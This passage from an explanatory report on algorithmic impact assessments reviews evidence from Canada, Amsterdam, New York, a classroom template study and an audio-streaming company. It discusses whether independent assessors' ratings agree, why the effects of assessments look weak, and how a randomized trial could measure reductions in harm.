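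There is less evidence on the quality of the assessments. Officials quoted in World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* think assessments improve when lawyers and subject experts take part. IT departments often ran the early ones alone. Almost half of the published assessments come from the immigration department, so even a careful review of them would provide little evidence about the rest of the government.

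Almost nothing is known about whether any Canadian system changed because of its assessment. The scoring rules require more safeguards at higher levels, so a department may well have added a review or a notice that it would otherwise have skipped. To show this, a researcher would need to compare the plans from before the assessment with the finished system. No published study appears to have done this, or to have counted how many people the resulting safeguards protected.

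### What students did with three templates

In a classroom study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) observed 38 students on an AI ethics course before and after they completed an impact assessment. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and representatives of the users. Each team assessed an invented video chatbot, either for general use or for screening job candidates, using one of three templates from the Canadian government, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft.

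Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and 15 of the 19 students whose rating changed became more concerned. Some students mentioned effects on people who would never use the product, such as workers who might lose their jobs. Nobody had listed such effects beforehand. More students also proposed ways to reduce a harm instead of only naming it.

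The harms the students noticed depended on their template. All five students who listed stereotyping as a top concern had used Microsoft's template, which has a question about it. Several students with the US government's template worried about children, and only that template has a question about them. This is encouraging for template writers, because a question evidently gets people to think about a harm. It also means the late rent could easily go unnoticed if no question led to it.

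The students said all three templates used vague terms, left out some kinds of harm, and included questions that did not fit a general-purpose product well. Those who used the Canadian template could not see how their answers became a score. One pointed out that the template gives credit for having a procedure without specifying what the procedure should contain.

Johnson and Heidari's study is small. They ran no significance tests and call their findings preliminary. All the teams used a template in a single 80-minute class, and students who had simply discussed the product for that time might have become just as concerned. Nobody built the chatbot, so the study cannot show whether greater concern leads to a safer product.

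### Would two teams agree?

If two competent teams gave the benefits model different ratings, its rating would depend partly on which team the city hired. The classroom study had between 10 and 12 teams and six combinations of template and product, so about two teams did each task. But Johnson and Heidari studied the students' opinions and did not compare the teams' ratings. One student said the answers could vary a lot depending on who filled in the form and when.

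No one appears to have published a test of how closely independent teams' ratings match when they assess the same AI system with the same method. This gap is serious because governments already attach legal requirements to such ratings.

Indirect evidence suggests that agreement between assessors may be poor. In Amsterdam, Deloitte approved a project that the Participation Council wanted stopped. They were probably answering different questions, since a consultant can find a model well made while a recipient thinks nobody should use it. In New York, the Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Deciding whether a company has posted an audit ought to be easier than judging how seriously a model affects people's rights.

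A proper test would also have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two teams each rate 100 systems and each calls 80 of them high-risk. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 70, that sounds respectable but is barely better than guessing. Statisticians use *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

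*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Here it is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

Governments could run such a test cheaply. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024), which covers trials of the IAMA (FRAIA in English), recommends that public bodies coordinate more, for example when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Two of those municipalities could complete the assessment separately and compare the results before they pool their work.

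### Assessment inside companies

The largest study of assessments in daily use comes from an audio-streaming company. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analysed 107 assessments of the company's recommendation and subscription systems and drew on interviews with eight employees. Product teams filled in a template of more than two dozen questions with help from a trained colleague.

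The teams found that one system made compilations of an artist's work only if the artist had a minimum number of tracks, so newer musicians could lose listeners. They also found that fraud checks could block genuine customers and that some models worked less well in countries where the company had little data.

Ashar and colleagues report that the process led to organised work on search and recommendations, less use of personal data and additional safety mechanisms. This is better evidence of change than is available from New York or Canada. But a list of improvements does not show how many of the 107 systems changed, whether the teams would have made the same changes anyway, or whether musicians or listeners were better off. The company was also studying its own process. The researchers say future work should look at how assessments can involve people who have experienced harm.

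The obstacles were mostly practical. Teams did not know how to measure fairness or what level of disparity should prompt them to act. Some had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood. Others depended on data from a team whose priorities they could not influence. Teams often lacked the time or engineers to run the recommended tests, and struggled to put this work ahead of other commitments until the company made it an official priority.

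An earlier study, *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), found similar pressures in interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The practitioners had trouble choosing measures and deciding which groups to compare. Business goals also led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. In the benefits example, the provider's customer is the city, and an applicant with a late payment has no contract with the provider.

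### Why the effects look weak

Poor templates are part of the explanation, but not the main one. The classroom study shows that people miss harms when no question prompts them, and the trial of the Impact Assessment Card suggested that presentation matters too. But Amsterdam used several good tools, and its reviewers still approved a model that failed in use. In New York, a better audit form would not help with an employer that decides the law doesn't apply.

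Self-assessment without effective penalties fits the New York evidence much better. The auditors there are independent, but employers decide whether to have an audit and, in practice, whether anyone sees it. Selbst (2021) points out in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that assessments rely on knowledge that only a system's creators have, so a regulator cannot easily carry them out instead. Heavier fines might produce more documents, but they would also give organisations more reason to write down as little as possible.

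Amsterdam complicates this account, because the city assessed its own model and dropped it even though it faced no obvious fine. Groot Wassink's explanation suggests that political criticism had the effect of a penalty. A company that sells hiring software to other companies is much less exposed to such criticism.

Assessments also often come too late to change a decision, or have no power over the people who made it. Amsterdam's elected city councillors learned about Smart Check in March 2023, after years of work and only months before the pilot. The Participation Council could change the list of variables but could not stop the project. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of earlier research in other fields, found several studies in which assessments came after the key policy decisions. Some health assessments never reached the decision-makers because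 they were not finished in time.

These explanations can all be true, and there is too little evidence to say how much each contributes. Better templates alone seem unlikely to achieve much. As with consultation, the city needs to do the assessment before it signs the contract and let an outside body refuse approval. It should also say in advance what result would stop it from signing.

The published record may also understate the effect of assessments. If a department starts an assessment, finds a serious problem and drops the project, it may never publish anything. That success would then be missing from the record, much as bad audits are in New York.

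### The missing measurements of harm

None of these studies measures whether assessments reduce harm. Wright and colleagues counted documents, Johnson and Heidari recorded opinions, and Ashar and colleagues described changes to products. Amsterdam measured wrongful flags, which is closer to measuring harm, but it did not track how the flags affected people's rent or debts. It was also a single project without a comparison, so it cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

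A government could test the effect of impact assessments with a fairly simple trial. Suppose 40 cities plan to buy the benefits model. The government picks 20 at random to complete a full assessment before signing, and the other 20 do only what the law already requires. A year later, researchers count the wrongly stopped payments and missed rent payments in all 40 cities. They would need to include cities that decided against the model, and count the caseworkers' mistakes there, because stopping a purchase is the largest effect an assessment can have. If the first group wrongly stopped an average of 500 payments per city and the second 700, the assessments would have prevented about 200 per city, give or take some chance variation.

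A trial comparing cities that do fundamental rights assessments with cities that don't will become harder in the EU in December 2027, when the assessments become compulsory for public bodies that start using high-risk models. Researchers could still compare the years before and after, but they would need figures from before, which most cities would have to start collecting now. Amsterdam had such figures for its caseworkers because it checked their decisions while building its model.
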